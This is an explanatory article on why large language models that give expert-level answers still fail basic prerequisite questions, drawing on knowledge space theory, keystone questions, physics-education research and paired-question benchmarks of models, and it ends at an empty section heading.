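# Expert-level AI answers that rest on unreliable basic knowledge

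## Basic knowledge and the expert answers that depend on it

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer medical examination questions, write software and prove theorems, often at or above the level of a trained professional. They also make mistakes on matters that seem far more basic than the work they have just done well. For example, *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that takes in both pictures and text can write a fluent report on a scan but fail to detect that the scan is flipped. If the scan is a chest film, every statement about left and right is then reversed. Clinicians check the body part, view, side and orientation of a scan before they diagnose anything.

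*Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) gives an example of a related error, printing two reports on the same chest X-ray. The radiologist found fluid around the left lung, but the report written by a GPT model puts it on the right. The GPT report then describes the fluid's clear outline on the frontal and side views, and nothing in its wording suggests a mistake.

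A *prerequisite* is a fact, concept or skill that a harder task supposedly requires. For example, reporting which side of a patient's body contains fluid requires telling the patient's left from right. An *expert-level answer* meets the standard a field sets for its qualified professionals. A *deployed model* is a model that people or organisations use for real work, together with the product through which they reach it, which adds its own instructions and tools. A *prerequisite violation* occurs when a model answers a harder question correctly but fails one that it supposedly depends on, such as when it reports fluid on the correct side but cannot tell left from right when asked directly. Reporting the fluid on the wrong side is an ordinary error, because the answer to the harder question is itself wrong.

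### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Developers don't enter facts one by one, and they don't have to teach arithmetic before algebra, since the training text contains both. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

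To produce an answer, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Newer systems also use computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links these steps to particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

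Researchers test models mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the percentage each model gets right. Many of the questions come from exams written for people, such as school tests, mathematics competitions and medical licensing exams. Every question counts equally, so a model that scores 95% could have missed the hardest 5% of the questions or the same number of questions on basic knowledge that the rest depend on.

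The models in question are capable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to produce and release a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem posed in 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically, and that the Lean community certified it the day after its release. In October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

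*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four fast models that return a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. The best score on medical licensing exam questions was 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks right above wrong and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best score for spotting a blood clot in the lungs on a CT scan was 0.54. Ability can therefore be uneven within one profession, but this is not a prerequisite violation, because answering a written exam question doesn't require finding a clot on a scan.

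### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They pictured the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged line, with tasks that seem similarly difficult on opposite sides of it. In their experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic assignments, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On product-innovation work, those with GPT-4 were about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. Those without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received a short introduction to prompting, according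 to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted about "jagged intelligence". His example was a leading model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to the study, and Karpathy acknowledged that the phrase might have come from there. O'Toole (2026) recounts the exchange in *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society.

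Jaggedness is a broader idea than prerequisite violation. It covers any pattern in which success on one task is a poor guide to success on a similar one. In people, by contrast, one skill often predicts others like it, as *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, points out. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the weak spots are opaque as well as local, so a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well. Whether a weak spot undermines a given expert answer depends on how the two tasks are related. The brand-strategy case, for example, was difficult, and the innovation work did not depend on it.

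### What an expert answer rests on

A small prescription makes the possible relations concrete. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, include among their illustrative cases a 17-kg child with an ear infection. The appropriate treatment is amoxicillin at 80 to 90 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, split into two doses. Since 17 × 80 = 1,360 and 17 × 90 = 1,530, the child should get between 1,360 and 1,530 mg a day, or 680 to 765 mg each time. (The AI system in their case recommended only "standard dosing" and left the child's weight out.)

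This answer *logically requires* the right units. Anyone who enters the same child's weight in pounds, about 37.5, and treats the figure as kilograms will get 3,000 mg a day or more, and more knowledge of pharmacology will not correct the result. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists unconverted units among the typical errors language models make in clinical calculations, along with proceeding when a required input such as weight is missing.

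Other items are basic because people *normally learn them earlier*. Schools teach arithmetic before algebra, and a pharmacist studies school chemistry before pharmacology. A pharmacist who has forgotten how to balance a chemical equation can still calculate the child's dose correctly, because no step of the calculation requires balancing one.

Other tasks are merely easier for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asks models how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Most people find this trivial but could not dose amoxicillin. If a model miscounts the mugs, that may be good evidence that it should not be used to count things in pictures, but it is no evidence that its amoxicillin dose is wrong.

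Only logical requirement makes an expert answer rest on the basic item. In practice it overlaps with the order of learning, since teachers have good reasons for putting addition before multiplication, and the best formal treatment of prerequisites inherits the overlap. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, use knowledge space theory, a framework from educational research of the 1980s. Write *a* ≼ *b* for "*a* is a prerequisite of *b*", and let *K* be the set of concepts that a learner has mastered. The theory admits *K* as a possible state of knowledge only if it is closed under prerequisites:

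if *b* ∈ *K* and *a* ≼ *b*, then *a* ∈ *K*.

A prerequisite violation is an apparent breach of this rule. Answers are only indirect evidence of *K*, so a single violation can come from a lucky guess on the harder question or a slip on the easier one.

Cui and colleagues argue that the rule should hold for any reliable reasoner, human or not, because the dependencies are part of mathematics itself. In their example, a model that fails 3 + 3 but gets 3 × 3 right has probably not reasoned its way to 9. The argument is convincing for that pair but weaker for their dependencies as a whole. They take these from New York State's school standards, which can reflect the order teachers find convenient as well as which skills logically depend on others.

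Saying that an answer "rests on" basic knowledge can mean that the knowledge justifies the answer or that it produced the answer. Three times three is nine because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, but a child who has memorised the times table gives the right answer without adding. The right answer is therefore little evidence that the child can add, even though addition justifies it.

One way to examine how a model produces an answer is to change the basic input and see whether the answer changes. *ModaLens* (2026) did this with MedGemma-27B, a medical model that reads X-rays. When the model also had the written radiology report, swapping the X-ray for another one changed its answer on 4.26% of trials. Without the report, the same swap changed 20.94% of answers. The replacement image usually came from the same patient, so many answers had no reason to change, and neither figure means much alone. Comparing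 them shows that the answers, which were nominally about the image, depended on it much less when the report was available.

### Three ways of failing at something basic

A model can get a prerequisite wrong for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge, have it but recall it unreliably, or state it correctly but fail to apply it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts that models lacked from facts they had stored but could not reliably recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction (for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and where did Oasis play its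 first gig?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 25% to 33%. When models reasoned first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as "stored" after one success in two tasks but as "known" only after success on all four questions. The name of a band's first venue is also not really a basic concept. Still, the result makes it unsafe to conclude from a wrong answer that the model lacks the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies the same gap with a lighter hint. The experimenters supply only the first token of the right answer, and the model has to produce the rest.

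A model can also fail to apply knowledge that it evidently recalls. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to complete a poem in it, the model supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words did not rhyme.

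Suppose a model recommends 1,360 mg twice a day for the child with the ear infection. That is 2,720 mg a day, twice the lower end of the proper range. Reading "per kilogram per day" as "per kilogram per dose" gives this total, and the Therapeutic Research Center warns human prescribers about the same mix-up in *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe*. Any of the three failures could have produced the number, and telling them apart takes more questions. The invented replies below show the patterns to look for.

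| Failure | Asked what "mg/kg/day" means | Asked for the dose ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absent | Wrong each time | 1,360 mg twice a day, ten times |
| Present, retrieved unreliably | Right on most tries | 680 mg twice a day seven times, 1,360 mg three times |
| Stated, not applied | Right each time | 1,360 mg twice a day, ten times |

The remedies differ too. Putting a definition of the unit into the prompt could fix the first model, which lacks the knowledge, but would probably do nothing for the third, which can already recite the definition. A test made up of definitions would catch the first model and pass the third. The model with unreliable retrieval would answer correctly on the dose seven times in ten, so a test that asks each question once would usually miss the problem.

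Real cases are harder to classify. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free products for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. In one reply about a 10-kg toddler, Claude correctly scaled the blood-filtering machine's clearance rate to the child's body surface area and used suitable equations for how the drug leaves the body. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, which it described as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing by 10 kg and by 24 hours gives 1.3 to 1.7, so the stated rate was ten times too high. The daily dose itself was at most half of 800 mg, the lowest amount for this child that the investigators had drawn from the literature.

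The model seems unlikely to have been completely ignorant of units, since it had just done a harder conversion correctly. It may have retrieved the knowledge unreliably or failed to apply it, and a single reply isn't enough to tell which. Repeated questioning did show that unstable answers were common across the products. When the same investigator asked the same product the same question three times, the recommended daily dose varied by anywhere from 0% to 1,000%.

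People make tenfold errors as well. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* attributes some of them to a misplaced decimal point, and cites a British review that found at least 29 deaths among children from medication errors of all kinds over eight years. When a nurse misplaces a decimal point, colleagues will rarely suspect that the nurse never learned decimals, because years of schooling and passed exams make that very unlikely. It is much less clear that passing exams justifies the same assumption about a model.

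## Why hard exams certify the basics in people

Two formal accounts explain when passing an exam justifies assuming that someone knows the basics. Knowledge space theory starts from the order in which people master skills, while the keystone framework, from research on language models, starts from the ways people get a concept wrong.

### Knowledge states

The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the cognitive scientist Jean-Claude Falmagne proposed knowledge space theory in 1985, partly because they thought a single score was too crude. The SAT, a US college admissions test, has a few dozen possible scores between 200 and 800, and two students with the same score may know different things. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) describes the alternative of working out each student's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types the student has mastered.

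Suppose a course teaches four skills: (a) adding whole numbers, (b) solving linear equations, (c) solving quadratic equations by factoring, and (d) plotting a point on a graph. Skill a is a prerequisite of b, b is a prerequisite of c, and d is independent. Four skills make 16 possible combinations, but only eight satisfy the closure rule, under which a student who has mastered a skill has also mastered its prerequisites.

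| Mastered among a, b and c | Without d | With d | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∅ | {d} | Yes |
| a | {a} | {a, d} | Yes |
| a, b | {a, b} | {a, b, d} | Yes |
| a, b, c | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c, d} | Yes |
| b | {b} | {b, d} | No, a is missing |
| c | {c} | {c, d} | No, a and b are missing |
| a, c | {a, c} | {a, c, d} | No, b is missing |
| b, c | {b, c} | {b, c, d} | No, a is missing |

If every combination were possible, a student who could solve quadratics might be unable to add, since four of the eight combinations that include c leave out a. The closure rule allows only two combinations that include c, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. An examiner who knows that a student has mastered quadratics therefore doesn't need to test addition or linear equations, only whether the student can plot a point.

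ALEKS, a teaching program built on the theory, uses this kind of inference to keep its tests short. It covers 416 types of problem in elementary-school mathematics but asks a pupil at most 35 questions. To test its predictions, researchers added one question to each assessment and left the answer out of the calculation. Across 125,786 assessments, the predictions correlated with the pupils' answers at 0.58, or 0.67 after allowing for careless mistakes (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match). A pupil's answers to some questions therefore help predict the answers to others, but imperfectly. A plain total score is probably a weaker guide to any particular skill. On California's Algebra I test in 2007, the average correlation between one question and the total was 0.36.

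Part of the looseness arises because a right answer isn't the same thing as mastery. Later versions of the theory give each problem type a probability β that someone who has mastered it makes a careless error, and a probability η that someone who hasn't makes a lucky guess:

P(right answer | mastered) = 1 − β

P(right answer | not mastered) = η

Suppose half the candidates have mastered a problem type, and those who have still get it wrong a tenth of the time (β = 0.1). On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A right answer therefore raises the probability of mastery from 50% to 78%, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125) ≈ 0.78. If candidates have to write the answer and a guess is right one time in a hundred, the probability rises to 99%. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple-choice tests for this reason.

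Careless errors create the opposite problem. Someone who has mastered ten prerequisites but slips on one easy question in fifty will get at least one of the ten wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Cui and colleagues point out that competent people can also violate prerequisites because a question on a prerequisite can be much harder than the question that depends on it. Occasional violations are normal in competent people, and only frequent ones can show that something is wrong.

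The closure rule also assumes that there is only one way to reach each skill. The general form of the theory drops this assumption. In one worked example from beginning algebra, a student can become able to graph a line by first learning either to graph integer functions or to multiply binomials and simplify quotients with exponents. Both routes include integer addition, equivalent fractions, multiplying decimals by whole numbers and plotting points. A student who graphs a line correctly has presumably mastered those four skills, but the examiner can't tell which of the others the student has. Adding more routes can further reduce the number of skills that a correct answer guarantees, because a new route may skip some of the skills that the existing routes share.

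The prerequisites in a knowledge space come from evidence about students. Researchers ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed one problem is practically certain to fail another, then refine the structure with data on which failures occur together. The resulting relations suit a program that will teach similar students, but they may not hold for a system that learned the same material in some other way.

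### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how people misunderstand concepts. They define a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules for whether a poem is a haiku. Let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that labels each item in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might hold.

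Nobody can check a student's judgment on every possible poem. A few examples are usually enough, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of examples that rules out every human misunderstanding:

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* ∈ *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

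The invented interpretations below show how this works. Numbers such as 5-7-5 give the syllables in each line.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-8-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistaken: 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Mistaken: any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken: 5-7-5, but never about snow | Yes | No | No |

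Suppose people only ever make the two mistakes in the middle rows. Then the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because everyone who misunderstands haiku will wrongly accept it. A model with the interpretation in the last row would pass the test by correctly rejecting that poem, but it would misjudge the snow poem. No examiner would think to include the snow poem, because no student makes that mistake.

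A keystone set for people is a valid test of language models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might hold, equals *F*ₕ. It is also valid under the weaker condition that none of the mistaken interpretations models might hold passes the test. A model that made only some of the human mistakes would meet this condition. But an examiner who has studied only human mistakes can't know that the condition holds, unless there is reason to think models misunderstand in the same ways as people.

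Without this assumption, a model's exam score still has some predictive value. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the score no longer supports conclusions about how well the model uses the concept outside the exam.

The framework has limits as an account of people. An interpretation always gives the same answer to the same example, so the framework can't account for slips or guesses. A keystone set is, by definition, one that nobody can pass while misunderstanding the concept, but this doesn't establish that any actual exam contains one.

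### From an exam score to the basics

Put together, the two accounts support an argument about someone who has passed a hard exam:

1. The candidate's right answers came from being able to solve the problems, and not from luck or advance sight of the answers.
2. Nobody can solve those problems while misunderstanding the basic concepts behind them.
3. Someone who understands a basic concept in the exam will also use it correctly elsewhere.

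It follows that the candidate will get the basics right at work. Examiners can do a lot to secure the first premise by setting new questions, asking for written answers and lengthening the exam. The second premise is the closure rule or, in the keystone framework's terms, the claim that every human misunderstanding would have led to a wrong answer somewhere in the exam. Neither theory establishes the third premise. Both treat mastery as something a person either has or lacks, whatever the setting.

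### Physics students who could calculate

Eric Mazur, who had taught introductory physics at Harvard since 1984, believed the second premise until he tested it. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls reading in 1990 about a test of elementary mechanics by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes. They had found that students could recite Newton's third law, under which two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, and still believe that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes on the truck. Mazur gave the test to his own class. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on the test than on its midterm exam, which covered the apparently much harder topic of rotating bodies.

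In the spring of 1991 Mazur put two problems about electric circuits on the same midterm. In one, students had to say what happens in a simple circuit when a switch closes. The other was a standard textbook problem in which they had to write and solve two equations using Kirchhoff's laws (the rules for how currents and voltages add up). Most physicists would call the first problem easy and the second harder.

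About 52% of the students had scores on the two problems that were within three points of each other, 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem, and 9% did worse on the standard one. Some scored zero on the conceptual problem and ten out of ten on the standard one. The 52% includes students who did badly on both, so it doesn't measure how many understood circuits. Mazur saw the same tendency in many other pairs of problems during the rest of the semester.

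These are prerequisite violations if students must be able to answer the qualitative question before they can do the calculation, and in one sense they don't need to. The equations imply the right answer about the switch, but a student can write and solve them by following a procedure, without working out that implication. Mazur attributes this to students memorising recipes. Like a child who can recite the times table but can't add, they gave answers that the basic concept justifies without using the concept to reach them. An exam of standard problems will pass such students year after year and give their teachers no reason to suspect a problem.

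The wrong answers followed a pattern, however. More than 40% of the class believed that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery, and that this current would split at one junction and rejoin at the next. In fact, closing the switch gives the current an easier path, so the battery delivers more. This supports the idea that human misunderstandings are few and regular, but it also shows that a respectable university exam can fail to detect one of the most common.

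The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that grew out of the work of Halloun and Hestenes, uses this regularity. It covers basic mechanics in language that someone who has never studied physics can follow, and its wrong options are based on what students said in interviews. Hake (1998) writes in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* that people with no grasp of Newton's mechanics may score below the 20% expected from blind guessing, because the wrong options match what they believe. Physicists mostly accept that a low score shows a lack of understanding, but they disagree about whether a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force.

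Hake collected results on this test and its predecessor from 62 courses with 6,542 students. To compare classes that started at different levels, he divided each class's average improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

*g* = (final % − initial %) / (100 − initial %)

The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and standard problems, had an average gain of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.04). The 48 courses that made substantial use of discussion and other active methods averaged 0.48 (standard deviation 0.14). At those averages, a class that began at 40% would end at about 54% with traditional teaching and 69% with active methods. Every traditional course fell below 0.3, and no course of either kind reached 0.7.

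Teachers chose whether to send in their results, and Hake acknowledges that this favours courses with high gains. The difference in gains between the two kinds of teaching may therefore be partly due to differences between the teachers. Selection is less likely to explain the low gains in traditional courses, since teachers with embarrassing results had the most reason to withhold them. But Hake compared class averages, so we can't tell from his figures how many students passed their course without understanding the basics.

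Another of Hake's results seems to conflict with Mazur's. In the 30 courses that also used the Mechanics Baseline test, a problem-solving test, class averages on the two tests had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is high partly because a class can average well on both tests even if some students do well on only one. Hake also argues that the Baseline test, unlike most traditional physics exams, can't be passed by following a procedure. Classes scored about 15 percentage points lower on it than on the concept test, so students did find the problem-solving test harder. Together, the results suggest that a hard exam is good evidence of basic understanding in people when its questions can't be answered by following a memorised procedure, and poor evidence otherwise.

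They also suggest that, in people, understanding the basics helps with harder problems. From 1991 Mazur replaced much of the lecturing with short conceptual questions, which students answered alone and then debated with their neighbours. Although he spent less class time on worked problems, his new students did better on average on his 1985 final exam than the students of 1985 had. In 2001 Crouch and Mazur reported that ten years of this teaching had improved both conceptual reasoning and quantitative problem solving. The students were different and the course changed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching concepts, but the results are what one would expect if understanding concepts normally helps people solve problems.

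### What doctors do with the science they learned

Doctors are a different test case, because they learn the basics thoroughly and then seem to stop using them. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, studied people at several levels of expertise as they diagnosed clinical cases. Those with more expertise drew less on biomedical knowledge, the science of how the body works and how disease disturbs it.

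Boshuizen and Schmidt considered three explanations: the knowledge might have decayed, it might still be present but unused, or it might have been packed into broader clinical concepts, a process they call *encapsulation*. In a second experiment, they asked participants to think aloud while diagnosing a case and to explain it afterwards. The experts mentioned biomedical science least during the diagnosis, but when asked to explain the case, they showed deeper knowledge of it than the novices or the intermediate participants. This is strong evidence against decay.

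Schmidt and Mamede (2020) give an example of encapsulation in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. The patient had a heart infection that had spread through the blood. Students explained the case step by step, from the use of contaminated syringes to each symptom. Experienced doctors instead used the single concept "sepsis", which stands for much of that chain.

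The same difference appears in memory. *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) found that people at intermediate levels remembered more of a written case than either novices or experts. The advantage disappeared when participants had limited time to read the case. This fits the idea that learners build up detail through slow reasoning that experts no longer need.

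Several findings reviewed by Schmidt and Mamede suggest that a concept such as "sepsis" works better for someone who has learned the basic science behind it, and that doctors can't safely forget that science. In one set of studies, students who learned the signs of diseases with an explanation of their causes diagnosed more accurately after a delay than students who learned the signs alone. In another, explaining cases aloud improved students' later diagnoses, but only for unfamiliar diseases, where they had to draw heavily on biomedical knowledge. *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* notes that experts, too, return to slower analytical reasoning outside their own specialty. The basics seem to matter most when a case doesn't fit a familiar pattern.

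Monajemi (2014), in *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, describes a long debate between the encapsulation account and a "two-worlds" view, in which biomedical and clinical knowledge remain separate. In interviews for *The perceived relevance, utility and retention of basic sciences in general practice* (2024), general practitioners said they had forgotten some of their basic science but still used it subconsciously. People can't reliably report their own unconscious reasoning, so the indirect measurements that Schmidt and Mamede cite are better evidence for that claim. One of the doctors said of paracetamol, which almost all clinicians use daily, "No one knows how it works, but we know it works." Doctors have no mechanism to encapsulate in that case, so they prescribe the drug based on evidence that it is effective.

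On balance, the research favours the view that doctors compile their basic knowledge rather than lose it, at least for the science that diagnosis draws on. They probably do forget many details they once needed for exams, but most of those details are basic only in the sense that students learn them first.

Mazur's students and experienced doctors both reach answers without working through the basics. The doctors built their shortcuts from the underlying science and can usually go back to it, whereas many of the students had learned only the shortcut. A correct answer looks the same in either case, so to tell them apart, an examiner has to ask for an explanation or change the problem until the shortcut fails.

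### How much of the contrast survives

People who pass hard exams, like models, don't always know the basics. Many of Mazur's students were strong candidates at a selective university, and they failed simple questions on material they had just used. Schmidt and Mamede report similar unevenness among doctors, whose performance on one clinical case did not predict their performance on another, even within the same specialty. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, that someone who understands a concept in an exam will use it correctly elsewhere.

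People and models do seem to differ in degree. Cui and colleagues found that when pupils answered a mathematics question correctly, they had also answered all of its prerequisite questions correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best model tested.

A second difference is that interviewing a few dozen students can lead to a question that catches the same mistake in thousands of others, because so many people share the same misconceptions. Halloun and Hestenes improved the testing of physics students this way. Examiners can do the same for models only after discovering the mistakes models typically make, which may be numerous and may differ from one model to the next. Mancoridis and colleagues make a good case that models can misunderstand in ways people don't. But they base their claim that human misunderstandings are few on familiar examples rather than measurement, and the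 physics research supports it only for a few well-studied topics.

There is also evidence of a person's basic knowledge from outside the exam. A newly qualified doctor has spent years learning the basics in roughly the order that the exams presuppose, and has treated patients under supervision. Teachers and colleagues therefore had many chances to notice a misunderstanding that the written exam missed. A language model has no such history, so judgments of its basic knowledge depend more on the exam score than they would for a person, even though the score is weaker evidence for a model.

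Mazur's method avoids much of this difficulty. He set an easy question and a hard one on the same concept, so he could see directly whether students who got one right also got the other right. Researchers can give a model such pairs without first assuming that it learns, or misunderstands, as people do.

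## Which questions models get right when one depends on another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave language models a paired test much like Mazur's in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, but the harder question in each pair contains the easier one. They took 732 short problems in school mathematics, programming and instruction-following and had GPT-4 write a harder version of each. People then checked that solving the harder version takes every step of the original and something more. One original asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are, so a model has to work out that there are six bedrooms to get the answer of twelve windows.

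They asked each question several times to estimate the probability of a right answer, *P*(*aᵢ*) for the easy question in pair *i* and *P*(*bᵢ*) for the hard one. From these they calculated a consistency score, the probability that a model gets an easy question right given that it has solved the harder version:

consistency = Σ *P*(*aᵢ*)*P*(*bᵢ*) / Σ *P*(*bᵢ*)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%. To interpret a score like this, we need to know how often the model gets the easy questions right overall. In mathematics, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% of the easy questions right overall and 96.6% when it also got the harder version right, so its success on a hard question barely helped predict its answer to the easy one. Success on the hard question was more informative for weaker models and for instruction-following. Llama 2 7B's rate on easy mathematics questions rose from 34.3% overall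 to 57.9% when it got the harder version right, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate in instruction-following rose from 84.2% to 91.8%.

Most of the mathematics mistakes that Yang and colleagues found in GPT-4 look like slips. In one problem it used Thursday's dancing time instead of Tuesday's, and in another it started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. If slips like these can happen on any question, solving the harder version of a problem does little to rule them out on the easier one. Yang and colleagues did not test people, but they assume a person who never made careless mistakes would score 100%.

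In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo break 91 hard questions based on college textbooks into simpler questions, then break those down again. The resulting dataset, DepthQA, has 1,571 questions at three depths: recalling a concept, applying a procedure, and analysing why something is so. GPT-4 Turbo also graded models' answers from 1 to 5. *Backward discrepancy* is how far a model's score on a question falls below its average score on the deeper questions that build on it, divided by 4. If a model scores 5 on the deeper questions and 3 on the simpler one, the discrepancy is 0.5.

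Llama 3 8B had a backward discrepancy, meaning it did worse on the simpler question than on the deeper one, on 23% of the questions that qualified for the comparison, with an average gap of about 1.3 points. It did worse on the deeper question more often (41%), but by a smaller average gap (0.9 points). In one case, Llama 3 70B recalled a complicated formula correctly but could not apply it in a simpler question. However, DepthQA's simpler questions often require a calculation where the deeper ones require an explanation, and a model could explain why a method matters without being able to carry it out. Some of these gaps may therefore reflect the difference between explaining and calculating rather than a missing prerequisite.

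### A map of school mathematics

In September 2026, Cui and colleagues extended the idea from pairs and small trees to a whole curriculum, and added a comparison with children. Their questions come from *XES3G5M*, a dataset that Liu, Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It records the classwork and homework answers of 18,066 Chinese third-graders on an online learning platform. Cui and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with pictures, then gave the remaining 4,118 questions to eight models in English translation.

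Cui and colleagues take their dependencies from the New York State standards, which list 480 concepts, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled each question with the concepts it requires. Question *p* counts as a prerequisite of question *q* if every concept *p* requires is a prerequisite of some concept *q* requires. They chose this rule because it is stricter than requiring only one such link, but the difference rarely matters, since questions require only 1.07 concepts on average.

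For each question *q* that a model answers correctly, the *prerequisite satisfaction ratio* (PSR) is the share of its prerequisite questions that the model also answers correctly:

PSR(*q*) = (prerequisites of *q* answered correctly) / (all prerequisites of *q*)

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. It gets one of the first question's two prerequisites right, for a PSR of 0.5, and 17 of the second question's 18, for a PSR of 0.94. Macro-PSR, the average of the two ratios, is 0.72. Micro-PSR, which pools the prerequisites, is 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The share of correct answers with every prerequisite right is zero.

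| | Accuracy | Micro-PSR | Difference | Correct answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 0.079 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.074 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 0.057 | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.013 | 25.4% |
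| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.012 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.014 | 48.2% |
| Pupils | 0.796 | 0.936 | 0.140 | 72.7% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the pupils do much better than the best model, Qwen3 80B, although they get fewer questions right overall.

In a second experiment, they put three solved questions into the prompt before the one they wanted answered. Questions on the same skill or with similar wording helped more than prerequisite questions, which they argue should help most if models build on prerequisites. Prerequisite examples raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 32B, the same as random examples, and lowered it by 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B. This is weak evidence about how the models organise their knowledge, because the comparison used 1,417 questions and 0.7 points is only about ten of them. A model that already knows the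 prerequisites would also gain little from the examples, just as a pupil who can already add gains little from seeing three sums before a word problem.

The third experiment tested whether stronger models know everything that weaker ones know. Cui and colleagues measured how fully the stronger model's correct answers included the weaker one's, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete inclusion. Groups of weak, average and strong pupils came close to 1, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.38. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions that Claude got right, compared with the 85% expected by chance.

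Cui and colleagues counted a question as known to a group of pupils if more than half of the group's answers were right. This gave the groups an advantage over the models because it hides individual slips. If 60% of weak pupils can answer a question, most strong pupils almost certainly can too. Two individual pupils would be a fairer comparison for two models, and their correct answers would probably overlap less.

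### What a correct answer predicts

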